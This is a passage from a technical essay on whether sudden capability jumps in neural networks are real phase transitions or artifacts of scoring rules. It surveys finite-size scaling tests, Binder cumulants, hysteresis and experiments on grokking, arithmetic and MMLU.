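Guessing gives about 0.4%. The curve is flat at first, then rises steeply but continuously, as the formula for the stored share predicts. The rise seemed more abrupt for a 410-million-weight model with 1.28 million biographies, going from near zero at a share of 0.3 to 80% at 0.4, but there were no measurements in between. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights showed similar thresholds on smaller sets of biographies.

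The validation loss is continuous and had the same kind of transition, so exact-match scoring can't be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues also found similar thresholds in tasks other than recalling memorized facts, when a model had to calculate the slope of a line or find the largest of 30 numbers. These tasks have far too many possible inputs to memorize.

In trained models, the rise is more gradual than in the theory. The five attributes contain about 46 bits per person, so 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. Other researchers had earlier estimated from experiments that a language model can store about two bits per weight, which gives the 70-million-weight model a capacity of 140 million bits. With these figures and the exponent of 0.283 that Gu and colleagues fitted to web text, the ideal learner would go from knowing nothing at a share of 0.25 to knowing everything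 at about 0.28. The trained model had reached only 58% at a share of 0.45.

Part of the discrepancy comes from training time, since the theory assumes a fully trained model. At a share of 0.3, longer training brought the 70-million-weight model to 40% accuracy. Some facts are also harder to learn than others. At a share of 0.4, the model's accuracy was 17% on birth dates but between 41% and 51% on each other attribute.

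Below the threshold, much longer training barely helped. With a biography share of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-weight model for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long as before. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy remained near zero. As they lowered the share, the number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy grew faster than a power law. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as they had extrapolated from higher shares. These results are consistent with a limit on the model's capacity, although a finite experiment can't rule out that the model would eventually have learned the biographies.

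The theory also implies that deleting some facts can help a model learn more facts overall, because each remaining fact then appears more often. With all 1.28 million biographies and a share of 0.2, the 410-million-weight model was at chance. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated them more often, accuracy rose to 23.5%. Accuracy was 39.8% when they kept 720,000 biographies, but only 1.2% when they kept 800,000.

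The continuous formula allows this collapse, even though it looks like a jump. Adding 11% more biographies makes each one rarer and raises the threshold M₀ by about 9%. At two bits per weight, all 720,000 biographies would fill only about 4% of the model's capacity. A 9% rise in the threshold is therefore enough to take an ideal learner from storing all the biographies to storing none.

### Single facts

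For a single fact, the steep slope becomes a jump in the large-size limit. A fact contains only a few bits, while the capacity at which it becomes worth storing can be many millions of bits. The rise from 0 to 1, measured in units of that threshold, therefore narrows as the threshold grows. For a body of facts that grows in proportion to the model, H/M₀ stays fixed, and the transition remains a slope with a kink at each end.

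The formula for M₀ also gives the lowest frequency at which a model of capacity M should store a fact:

f_min ∝ M^(−(α+1))

The exponent is one more than that of the scaling law for web text. To check this, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies whose frequencies followed a power law. The minimum frequency for 80% accuracy fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152 compared with a predicted 1.283. For published models, they used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a fact needed generally also fell as a power of model size.

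The quanta model leads to the same relation from different assumptions. If a model with N weights learns a number of quanta proportional to N, the rarest quantum it learns has a frequency proportional to N^(−(α+1)), and the model's loss falls as N^(−α). Gu and colleagues do not need to assume that web text consists of discrete skills. The measured exponent therefore supports the idea that models leave rare facts unlearned until they are large enough, but it doesn't show that everything else they learn also comes in separate units.

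## Which theoretical signatures tell the two mechanisms apart?

A solved model gives us a formula for the loss, so we know whether the loss itself jumps. For a trained network we have only measured curves, and either mechanism can produce the same steep curve. We can use the solved models to predict what else should happen under each mechanism when we change the scoring rule, enlarge the system or repeat the training. All of these tests require the loss on the task's answers, because the loss on general text can stay smooth while one skill appears suddenly.

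### Changing the scoring rule

Suppose that a score A is a function g of the loss ℓ, which in turn depends on the control parameter x. If both functions are smooth, the chain rule gives

dA/dx = g′(ℓ) · dℓ/dx

If the scoring rule is smooth, the score has a finite slope wherever the loss does, so the rule can make a smooth fall in the loss look steeper but can't turn it into a jump. A hard pass mark can produce a jump from a smooth change. In an example from Alpay and Alakkad, a model of size s has confidence 1 − 1/s in the right answer and passes if its confidence is at least 0.9. It fails at s = 9 and passes at s = 10, although its confidence rises by only 0.011.

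If the network samples its answers, exact match is a smooth function of the loss, e^(−kℓ) for a k-token answer. This limits how much of a rise it can produce. When the loss per token falls by Δ, exact match rises by at most

1 − e^(−kΔ)

For a 100-token answer, a fall of 0.001 in the loss per token can raise exact match by at most 9.5 percentage points. If exact match rises by 40 points between two neighboring models, the loss per token must have fallen by at least 0.005, and we can check whether that fall is unusually steep.

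When the order parameter jumps, as in the binary perceptron, any score that is a continuous, strictly increasing function of it also jumps at the same point. A change of metric can, however, hide a kink. In the percolation model, the success rate on a task that needs several items from the largest cluster rises from zero too gradually for anyone to see where the rise begins.

A saturated score can hide a jump. If accuracy per token jumps from 50% to 80%, exact match on 100 tokens rises from about 10⁻³⁰ to 2·10⁻¹⁰, and both values are indistinguishable from zero in any practical test. Near the top of the scale, a hundredfold drop in the error rate, from 0.1% to 0.001%, raises accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.999%. Averaging over runs also hides jumps. If the points at which runs jump are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of 2.6σ,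 however abrupt the individual jumps are.

A smooth curve from one finite system does not rule out a transition. The binary perceptron, for example, has a first-order transition even though its average error is smooth at any finite size. Changing the metric can show that the scoring rule contributes to a jump, but we need to compare systems of several sizes to find out whether the loss has a transition.

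### Enlarging the learning system

How quickly a steep change sharpens depends on what kind of change it is. Near a first-order transition at x\*, the odds of the new state grow as e^(ND(x − x\*)), where N is the number of weights and D is a constant. As in the binary perceptron, the probability of that state therefore rises from 10% to 90% over a width of

2·ln 9 / (ND) ≈ 4.4/(ND)

A second-order transition sharpens more slowly. Let t be the distance from the transition, positive on the side where the network learns, and suppose that the order parameter m has a probability proportional to e^(−N·f(m)), with

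f(m) = −(t/2)·m² + (1/4)·m⁴

This is the simplest free energy whose minimum moves continuously away from zero. If we write m = z/N^(1/4), the exponent becomes

(t√N/2)·z² − (1/4)·z⁴

The size and the distance now appear only in the combination t√N. Systems of different sizes therefore have the same curve once we rescale the axes, and the width of the transition shrinks as 1/√N. Zhao gives the general form, in which the score depends on (x − x\*)·N^(1/ν) and the exponent ν differs between systems. For the random graph in the percolation model, the width shrinks as M^(−1/3), where M is the number of items.

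The width settles at a fixed value in a crossover, and also in a jump made by the metric if the loss has a smooth limiting curve. In the perceptron with continuous weights, for example, both the error and the chance of getting ten answers in a row right approach smooth functions of the amount of data as the network grows.

The fluctuations between runs provide a second measurement. We train many copies of the network that differ only in their random numbers, measure m in each, and compute

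χ = N · (variance of m)

Far from a transition, m is an average over many weakly correlated weights, so its variance falls as 1/N and χ stays about the same as N grows. At a first-order transition, half of the copies are in one state and half in the other. If the states differ by G in m, the variance is at least G²/4, and χ grows in proportion to N. *Finite size scaling for 4-flavor QCD with finite chemical potential* (2012) derives the same growth for two states with some spread around each. At the second-order transition above, m is about N^(−1/4), so χ grows as √N.

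| Change in the loss | Width | Peak of χ | After a hundredfold enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | ∝ 1/N | ∝ N | 100 times narrower, peak 100 times higher |
| Second-order transition (model above) | ∝ 1/√N | ∝ √N | 10 times narrower, peak 10 times higher |
| Crossover | constant | constant | no change |

Physicists used fluctuation peaks to settle a similar dispute about quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons. At very high temperatures these particles stop being bound together, and the change is steep. *QCD Phase Diagram* (2009) describes simulations with a pronounced peak that became neither higher nor narrower when the volume increased eightfold, so the change is a crossover. The same test does detect a transition in simulations of gluons alone, where the peak grows in proportion to the volume, as it does at a first-order transition (*Lattice QCD*,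 2014).

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to modular arithmetic, but it computes χ by multiplying the variance by the number of training runs, which is the same at every size, instead of by N. With this definition, the peak levels off at a first-order transition with a fixed gap and would normally shrink at a crossover. A peak that grows means that the runs differ more from one another as size increases.

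### Where the Binder curves cross

To locate a transition without knowing its exponents, physicists use the Binder cumulant, which compares two averages over the copies:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3·⟨m²⟩²)

where ⟨m²⟩ is the average of m² and ⟨m⁴⟩ the average of m⁴. If the network has learned nothing, m varies around zero in a normal distribution, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ is exactly 3·⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. If every copy has learned and m is either +m₀ or −m₀, then ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. Enlarging the system pushes U toward 0 on one side of the transition and toward 2/3 on the other. At the transition itself, U does not depend on the size, so the curves for different sizes cross there. The table shows U for the second-order model.

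| Distance t from the transition | U for N = 100 | U for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Researchers have found such crossings in models of learning. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), the cumulants for a teacher-student model cross at one value of the training step size, and after rescaling they fall on a single curve. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies the same test to an associative memory, a network that restores stored patterns from damaged versions. The crossing helps show that the network's failure when it stores more than a certain number of patterns is a real transition.

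The values 0 and 2/3 assume that m is equally likely to be positive or negative. Many measures of what a network has learned are always positive. Away from a transition, such a measure clusters around one nonzero value, so U is close to 2/3 on both sides. *Scaling behaviors at quantum and classical first-order transitions* (2023) describes what happens in between. When copies divide between two values a and b, U dips, and its lowest possible value is

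1 − (a² + b²)² / (12·a²·b²)

At a first-order transition, the dip in U remains however large the system becomes. It is deep when one value is much smaller than the other, reaching −7.5 when b = 10a. But U dips only to 0.56 in the high-temperature binary perceptron, where the overlap jumps from 0.58 to 1, and a dip that small is easy to miss.

### When enlargement misleads

A crossover can keep sharpening over a wide range of network sizes before it stops. If we add a small constant push toward learning, −h·m, to the second-order free energy, m is never exactly zero and the transition becomes a crossover with a width of about h^(2/3). In small networks, random fluctuations are larger than the effect of the push, so the width still shrinks as 1/√N. With h = 0.001, this continues up to about 10,000 weights. A researcher who compared networks of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 weights would find every sign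 of a second-order transition.

Random training data can make a first-order transition look second-order. Each data set has its own transition point, and these points vary by an amount on the order of 1/√N. *Weak first order transition in the three-dimensional site-diluted Ising antiferromagnet* (2007) shows that, for magnets with randomly missing atoms, the width of the transition shrinks only as 1/√N when results are averaged over samples. The average fluctuation peak grows at most as √N instead of N, because only about one sample in √N is in the middle of its own transition at any given point. These are the same powers as in the second-order model above. Bi and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the data fixed and varying only the starting weights, although the transition point then depends partly on the chosen data set.

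The most serious mistake is to enlarge the answer instead of the learning system. For small error rates, exact match is approximately

e^(−k(1−p))

where k is the number of tokens and p is the accuracy per token. It depends only on the product k(1 − p). If we plotted exact match for many answer lengths against this product, all the curves would coincide. The width in p would shrink as 1/k, just as a first-order transition narrows as 1/N. The agreement would look excellent, but it would be a property of the scoring rule, and the network need not have changed at all.

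This mistake is easy to make because larger problems often have longer answers, as in addition with more digits. Grading the same number of digits at every size prevents it. Bi and colleagues avoid it by increasing the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, which keeps the answer a single number. They argue that changing the network's width or depth would compare different kinds of model. But their network has a fixed width, and they acknowledge that its capacity could become the limiting factor at much larger moduli. In the solved models, the weights, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, which is closer to what the theory requires.

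### Hysteresis

At a first-order transition, the result depends on the direction of approach. To test for this, we can train a network, add some data, continue training from the same weights, and repeat, then remove the data in the same steps. If each state persists beyond the transition point, the curves for adding and removing data form a loop.

Luo and Wong found such a loop in simulations of their perceptron with noisy examples. The error jumped at 4.84 examples per weight as they increased the data, and at 4.29 as they decreased it. Their theory predicted a transition at 5.95, outside the loop. They attribute the mismatch to the finite size of the simulated network and to a simplifying assumption about the shape of the loss. The loop is therefore stronger evidence that two competing states exist than that the predicted position is right.

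They also found that the line of first-order transitions ends at a critical point. Beyond that point, where the penalty on large weights is stronger, the poor state changes into the good one unevenly but continuously. Similarly, water under high enough pressure passes from liquid to vapor without boiling. A network that shows no loop under one training setup may therefore show one under another.

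A metric that depends only on the loss cannot create a hysteresis loop, because it retraces its path whenever the loss does. Slow training can create one if the network has not caught up with the latest change in the data, but a slower sweep removes this kind of loop. A loop caused by metastability should hardly narrow in a large network, even if the sweep is ten times slower, because the time to escape a metastable state grows exponentially with the size of the system.

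The linear model of grokking shows another way to get a false positive. With fewer examples than dimensions, a student with random starting weights keeps its error in the directions the examples don't cover, while one that starts from the teacher's weights keeps zero error. The two sweeps therefore give different curves, even though the loss has a flat valley rather than two competing minima. A small penalty on large weights would give the loss a single minimum and remove the difference between the curves.

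### Runs that split into two groups

Near a first-order transition, separate runs at the same setting can end in two groups with different losses. A split in the scores alone doesn't establish such a transition, because exact match can produce two groups of scores from runs whose losses form a single group.

Suppose many runs produce 100-token answers with independent token errors, and their per-token error rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%. A third of the runs fall in each tenfold range, so the error rates form a single group with no peaks. The table shows the runs' exact-match scores.

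| Exact match | Error rate per token | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 1.6%–10% | 27% |
| 20–40% | 0.9%–1.6% | 8% |
| 40–60% | 0.5%–0.9% | 8% |
| 60–80% | 0.2%–0.5% | 12% |
| 80–100% | 0.01%–0.2% | 45% |

The reason is that exact match is close to 1 for all error rates far below one in a hundred and close to 0 for all rates far above it. Only a narrow range gives intermediate scores. For error rates spread in this way, the density of runs at score A is proportional to

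1 / (A · ln(1/A))

which is lowest at A = 37%, whatever the length of the answer. With only ten runs, there is about a one-in-seven chance that none at all will score between 30% and 70%.

Plotting the loss instead removes this illusion, but counting peaks is unreliable on any scale. The same error rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis but form a single peak near zero on a linear one. An empty gap is more robust, because a continuous, strictly increasing change of scale can stretch or shrink a gap but can't fill it. Bi and colleagues use such a criterion, requiring a gap wider than one standard deviation and a balanced number of runs on each side.

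Even a gap between two peaks needs checking at several system sizes. *Finite Size Scaling in 2d Causal Set Quantum Gravity* (2017) warns that two peaks at one size do not establish a first-order transition, and treats the growing separation between them as its strongest evidence. According to *Density of states and Fisher's zeros in compact U(1) pure gauge theory* (2012), as the system grows, the separation approaches a nonzero value at a first-order transition and zero at a second-order one. In solved models like those described here, a barrier separates the two states, so runs that fall between them should also become exponentially rare with increasing system size.

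The runs must also have finished training. If the loss drops suddenly in every run but at different times, a snapshot taken between the first and last drops shows two groups. The drops are real, but the high-loss runs have not dropped yet. Longer training distinguishes this case from a lasting split, unless the metastable state lasts longer than the experiment.

### Where the threshold lies

A threshold that the metric creates should move when we change the metric. In the power-law model of exact match, doubling the answer length moves the threshold to a network 2^(1/a) times as large, where a is the exponent of the loss. Changing the pass mark also moves it. A genuine transition occurs in the order parameter R. If g is continuous, a score g(R) can jump only where R jumps, so every score that depends on R and isn't saturated jumps at the same place.

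To compare answer lengths fairly, we should keep the task fixed. A longer addition problem may require carrying across more digits, so the network may actually learn it later. It is safer to group short questions and give credit only if all k answers in a group are right, because then only the grading changes with k.

This test is reliable for first-order transitions, but second-order ones can fail it. In the percolation model, the transition is always at c = 1. If a task needs m items from the largest cluster, its success rate reaches 10% at c = 1.05 when m is 1, at 1.58 when m is 5, and at 2.49 when m is 20. The visible threshold therefore depends on how strict the task is, even though the transition doesn't move. The scores all start to rise above zero at c = 1, but a small test set can easily miss that point.

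A crossover in the loss has no single location either. *Is there still any Tc mystery in lattice QCD?* (2010) explains that no measurable quantity is a true order parameter for quark matter, because its change is a crossover. Different quantities change fastest at different temperatures, typically between 150 and 170 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature). Those differences would remain in a larger system. At a genuine transition, different quantities also give slightly different locations in a finite system, but these differences shrink as the system grows, as does the width of the transition.

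Agreement between scores is weak evidence if they are all graded the same way. Two strict tests with answers of equal length will rise together whatever causes the rise. A smooth but very fast fall in the loss will also make many scores rise at almost the same point, so it is necessary to check what happens in larger systems too.

### Changes inside the network

Researchers can also measure the network's weights or internal activity. In modular arithmetic, for example, they can track how strongly the network represents numbers as waves, which it uses to help compute the answer. Zhao calls such quantities progress variables and recommends looking for ones that change before the score does.

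Both mechanisms can produce gradual internal progress, so observing it doesn't tell them apart. We should expect it when the metric makes the jump, because the network is improving steadily. But it can also precede a real transition. In the binary perceptron, the overlap with the teacher rises smoothly from 0 to 0.58 and then jumps to 1. A researcher who saw only the smooth rise might wrongly conclude that no jump was coming.

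Progress on an internal measure can also look gradual or sudden depending on the scale. In Nam and colleagues' model of separate skills, a skill's strength grows exponentially at first, so on a logarithmic scale it initially rises in a straight line. If the strength starts at a millionth of its final value, it reaches a thousandth of that value halfway to the midpoint of the rise. At that point, the logarithm has covered half the distance to its final value, while the strength itself has covered only 0.1%. Both descriptions are correct, but neither is enough to determine whether the rise becomes a jump in the large-size limit.

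Internal measures are more useful candidates for the order parameter. Bi and colleagues compare the variation in the network's activity along its five strongest directions with the variation along all the others, and take the logarithm of the ratio so that the measure doesn't saturate. They argue that training loss and test accuracy cannot serve as order parameters because these quantities don't probe the network's internal structure. That seems too strict as a general rule. In the solved perceptrons, the error on new examples is a strictly decreasing function of the overlap, so it jumps whenever the overlap does.

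Zhao and Ren treat continuous scores and internal probes as complementary. A measure that moves before the score may have no effect on it, so Zhao asks for interventions. Removing an internal component should destroy the ability, and copying its activity from a working network should restore it. Interventions can show that the ability depends on a component, but a component that formed gradually would also pass. To learn whether it formed through a transition, we have to apply the size and run-to-run tests to the internal measure.

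### The tests side by side

| Test | If the metric makes the jump | If the loss has a transition | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a smooth score | The jump disappears | A jump survives any continuous, strictly increasing score | Saturation and averaging hide jumps, and every finite system has a smooth average |
| Enlarge the learning system | The steepness settles at a fixed value | The width shrinks toward zero, as 1/N if first-order and usually more slowly if second-order | Longer answers also sharpen exact match, random data widen a first-order transition, and a crossover can sharpen for a while |
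| Measure fluctuations in the loss or order parameter | The peak of N times the variance levels off | The peak keeps growing with N | Leaving out the factor N changes what to expect |
| Compute Binder cumulants | No lasting crossing or dip | Curves for different sizes cross at one point, or a dip remains at every size | The dip can be shallow, and measures that are always positive lack the usual values |
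| Sweep the data up and down | The score retraces its path | First-order: a loop. Second-order: none | Slow training and flat valleys also make loops |
| Compare finished runs | One group in the loss, perhaps two in exact match | First-order: two groups in the loss, with a gap that empties as the system grows | Too few runs, or runs that are still training |
| Change the answer length or pass mark | The threshold moves | Unsaturated scores jump or leave zero at the same point | After a second-order transition, the visible rise still moves |
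| Measure internal changes | Gradual progress | The order parameter jumps or has a kink, though it may also rise gradually beforehand | The scale of the measure can make the same change look gradual or sudden |

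## What have these tests shown in trained networks?

Most published scaling curves come from one training run per model size, which is too few for most of these tests. A few groups have trained enough networks to compare runs or to enlarge the system, mostly on small tasks.

### Hundreds of runs on addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate runs split into two groups. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote each answer backwards and received hints for lining up the digits. The researchers varied the width and the number of layers separately, and trained 200 networks from different random seeds at each size.

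At many network sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that failed. The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the average score rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the long problems right. The share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually with size, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

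This can produce sudden jumps in ordinary scaling curves. Suppose, for example, that the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If we train one network per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success, which can come at any of the four steps. In most other cases, the curve goes up and down. In Zhao and colleagues' data, some seeds gave nearly straight scaling curves and others gave sudden jumps.

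Exact match can turn a single group of losses into two groups of scores, so they also used a continuous measure: the highest loss on any token of each answer, averaged over all problems. The runs still formed two groups at the sizes where accuracy had split, so the all-or-nothing scoring rule can't be the only cause.

The split may not be permanent. Training stopped after 30,000 steps, when the networks had converged for numbers of the lengths they trained on. Some of the failing runs might have learned to handle longer numbers with more training.

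Zhao and colleagues also trained 250 networks per size to count from one number to another. As the networks got wider, average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose. The successful runs improved steadily with width, so the dip occurred because the share of successful runs fell before recovering. One-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never succeeded on the long sequences at any width.

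### Reinitialized language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They report 80 runs per mixture, although their appendix gives 20 per mixture for one set of results on the larger model.

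With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. Every run of the larger model reached that level with only 10%.

A model that guesses among the four options gets 25%, so a model that scores near zero usually fails to give a valid answer. The jump therefore mainly reflects learning the answer format, which is a narrower ability than answering exam questions. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that also attributes sudden gains on MMLU to the format.

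The runs also formed separate groups when measured by their loss on the MMLU answers. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak, gave p < 0.001. Even failing runs with similar accuracy fell into separate groups by loss. The training loss, by contrast, had one smooth peak, so a model's loss on its training mixture can fail to indicate whether it has learned the task.

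The experiment has three weaknesses:

- The runs share nearly all of their pretrained weights, so they probably vary in a different way from models trained separately from scratch.
- The smaller model went through the data twice and the larger one five times, so the comparison between them mixes the effects of size and training time.
- The number of peaks depends on the scale, so the dip test could give a different result on the logarithm of the loss.

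A third experiment trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". All the questions in the training data fit both rules, so the networks were tested on sentences for which the rules give different questions. With three layers, the accuracies of 80 runs formed a single cluster around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

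The larger networks that scored 0% had learned the wrong rule. This resembles the linear student with too few examples, which can reach different solutions because the data don't determine the answer. The other sentences in the training data, which the networks only had to copy, made the correct rule more likely but never guaranteed it.

### A challenge to both camps

In these experiments, the runs remain in separate groups even when measured by their loss, although Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a suitable continuous measure usually turns a sudden jump into smooth improvement.

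The results also suggest that a network can learn an ability at a smaller size than the one where its score jumps. Zhao and colleagues find a minimum size below which no run succeeds, but some runs succeed at sizes well below those where most do. When a curve has only one run per size, a sudden jump may only reflect chance differences between runs.

Near the first-order transition of a finite binary perceptron, runs also fall into two groups while the chance of success rises smoothly. But the same pattern would appear if the chance of success rose over an equally wide range however large the system became. Zhao and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because model size is already their control parameter, and they have no separate measure of system size to increase.

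### Enlarging modular addition

Bi and colleagues did vary a separate measure of size. They trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo a prime p. The control parameter was the share of all p² addition problems in the training set, and they treated p as the system size. Their order parameter, as described earlier, measures how far the network's activity is concentrated in a few directions. They trained 9,800 networks on addition, in two sweeps:

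| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training shares | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Runs per setting | 50 | 50 |
| Training share where Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favor of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

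The order parameter rose more steeply for larger primes. The Binder curves crossed near a common training share, and the crossing did not drift significantly with size in either sweep. We would expect both results at a transition.

Bi and colleagues then asked whether the peak in the fluctuations between runs keeps growing with p. They fitted its height with a power of p, as expected at a transition, and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off as at a crossover. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters, but both formulas have two, so only the closeness of fit matters here. If each fit used one peak per prime, the AIC difference of 11.4 in the first sweep means that the crossover formula's squared error was about 2.4 times that of the power law, and the difference of 16.8 in the second sweep means that it was about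 16 times as large.

This is good evidence against that particular crossover formula, which Bi and colleagues describe as a simple alternative. The formula can't grow faster than in proportion to p, but a real crossover might sharpen quickly at first and level off only at much larger sizes. The primes cover less than a tenfold range, so a power law could fit such a crossover well.

The order parameter may also inflate the growth, because it has no upper limit. If its value in networks that have learned the task increases with p, the gap between successful and unsuccessful runs widens, which is enough to make the peak grow.

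### Is the modulus a good measure of size?

Varying the modulus p keeps the kind of task and the network the same, but the number of possible problems grows from 2,809 at p = 53 to 157,609 at p = 397. At a fixed training share, the number of examples per weight therefore grows 56-fold. In the solved perceptron models, this ratio stays fixed as the models grow.

Larger systems also get fewer passes through their training data. Every network trained for at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At a training share of 0.4, this allows about 18,000 passes for the smallest prime but only about 325 for the largest. Some of the larger systems might not have finished learning, which would add to the differences between runs. Bi and colleagues averaged the order parameter over roughly the last 1,000 steps, but this average would not reveal a network that was about to grok.

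The crossing point moved from 0.390 in the first sweep to 0.418 in the second, a shift larger than the second sweep's spread of 0.019. Coarse spacing may explain this, because the first sweep had no training shares between 0.40 and 0.50 and the researchers estimated the crossing by drawing straight lines between widely spaced points. The estimate also depends on which crossings are counted, and another estimate from the first sweep is 0.411. The shift doesn't refute a common crossing, but it leaves the position uncertain by about 0.03.

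Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results, with AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7. The researchers also tried to measure the transition's exponents, but failed. Their estimates of 1/ν, which determines how fast the transition narrows, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared. Their evidence supports a transition in the network's internal activity over this range of sizes, but they did not test whether the loss itself has one.

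### First-order or second-order?

In the first sweep, the lowest Binder value was close to zero, which Bi and colleagues interpret as leaning toward a continuous transition. In the second sweep, it was negative for the two largest primes, as can happen at a first-order transition. But the runs at these primes formed a single group, so Bi and colleagues leave the order of the transition unresolved.

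The two findings could both hold if the runs split unevenly between two competing states. Under the formula for two such states, the Binder value can reach −0.67 only if the order parameter is at least 4.2 times as large in one state as in the other. At exactly that ratio, only about 5% of the runs, or two or three of the 50, would be in the higher state. Bi and colleagues' test for two groups would miss such a split because it requires the groups to be balanced. A few unusual runs would have the same effect without a second state, and 50 runs are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

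A theory of first-order grokking suggests looking for the two states inside each network instead. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analyze networks trained with noisy gradient descent until their weights settle into a stable distribution. For each hidden neuron, the order parameter Φ measures how strongly the neuron has picked up a useful feature of the task. Its probability is proportional to

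e^(−d·S(Φ))

where d is the size of the input and S plays the role of a free energy. At first, S has its lowest point at Φ = 0. More data or less noise lowers a second minimum, at which the neuron has learned the feature.

When the two minima become equally deep, only some of the neurons switch. Each switch reduces the network's remaining error, which reduces the benefit of switching for the other neurons. The two minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of the control parameter, while a growing share of neurons moves to the new state. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapor, where droplets form gradually while the rest remains vapor.

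Individual neurons therefore jump, but the network's error changes continuously, with an abrupt change in slope where it starts to fall. For addition modulo 401, the calculated mixed phase lies between noise levels of about 0.227 and 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% across it. Every wide network in this phase contains both kinds of neurons, so separate runs don't need to split into two groups. The theory is compatible with the single group of runs that Bi and colleagues observed. Measuring neurons within each network would test it better.

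Rubin and colleagues made such a measurement on a different task, where the teacher's output was a linear function plus a smaller cubic term. They trained 200 networks at each of several scales, increasing the width, input dimension and amount of data together. As the scale increased, the onset of learning the cubic term sharpened near a noise level of 0.18, and the distribution of neurons approached the predicted one. This directly tests whether the change in trained networks sharpens with size, and the result supports a transition.

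Rubin and colleagues' theory explains sudden feature learning better than it explains the delay in grokking. It describes networks at the end of training and averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. In the modular addition model, the training set contains every possible problem, so no unseen problems remain to test generalization. For that task, the researchers solved their equations numerically and compared the result with weights from earlier work, but did not train their own ensemble of networks.

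### Gradient avalanches

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) proposes a different account, based on how changes spread through the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Wang places the weights on a random graph and sets a threshold that only the largest 10% of the gradients exceed. Each of these passes 30% of its value to its neighbors, which may push them over the threshold too. The size of this avalanche is the number of gradients that pass on part of their value.

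The largest avalanche in a network with N weights grows as N^D. Wang reports that D rises from 0.90 before learning to 1.20 afterwards, compared with 0.99 for random gradients. The tests covered eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, with six runs at each size. At these exponents, the largest avalanche in the biggest network is about 18 times as large as in the smallest before learning, and about 47 times as large afterwards.

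The task was XOR, in which the network has to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. XOR has only four possible examples, and Wang used all four for both training and testing. Because no examples were held out, the experiment does not measure grokking in the usual sense, where a network memorizes first and generalizes later. Wang relies on a companion study for a similar result in modular addition.

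Although Wang calls the method finite-size scaling, it does not test whether the change sharpens as networks get larger. All eight network sizes go into one estimate of D, so we can't compare how quickly D changes in small and large networks. D = 1 matches random gradients, but a smooth curve can also cross that value, so crossing it does not by itself show a transition. The result is evidence that gradients become more strongly related during learning, which could happen at a transition or a smooth crossover.

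### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

An earlier study, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used the loss on general text as the horizontal axis. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights throughout training. They also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion weights on different amounts of text.

Performance improved from the beginning on eight of twelve benchmarks. On the other four, it stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of the math benchmark GSM8K. Question format probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples, improved from the start.

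On the two exams, Du and colleagues found the threshold in the Brier score as well as in the probability of the correct answer. Lower Brier scores are better, and always giving each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold but were no better than this baseline until the loss reached about 2.2.

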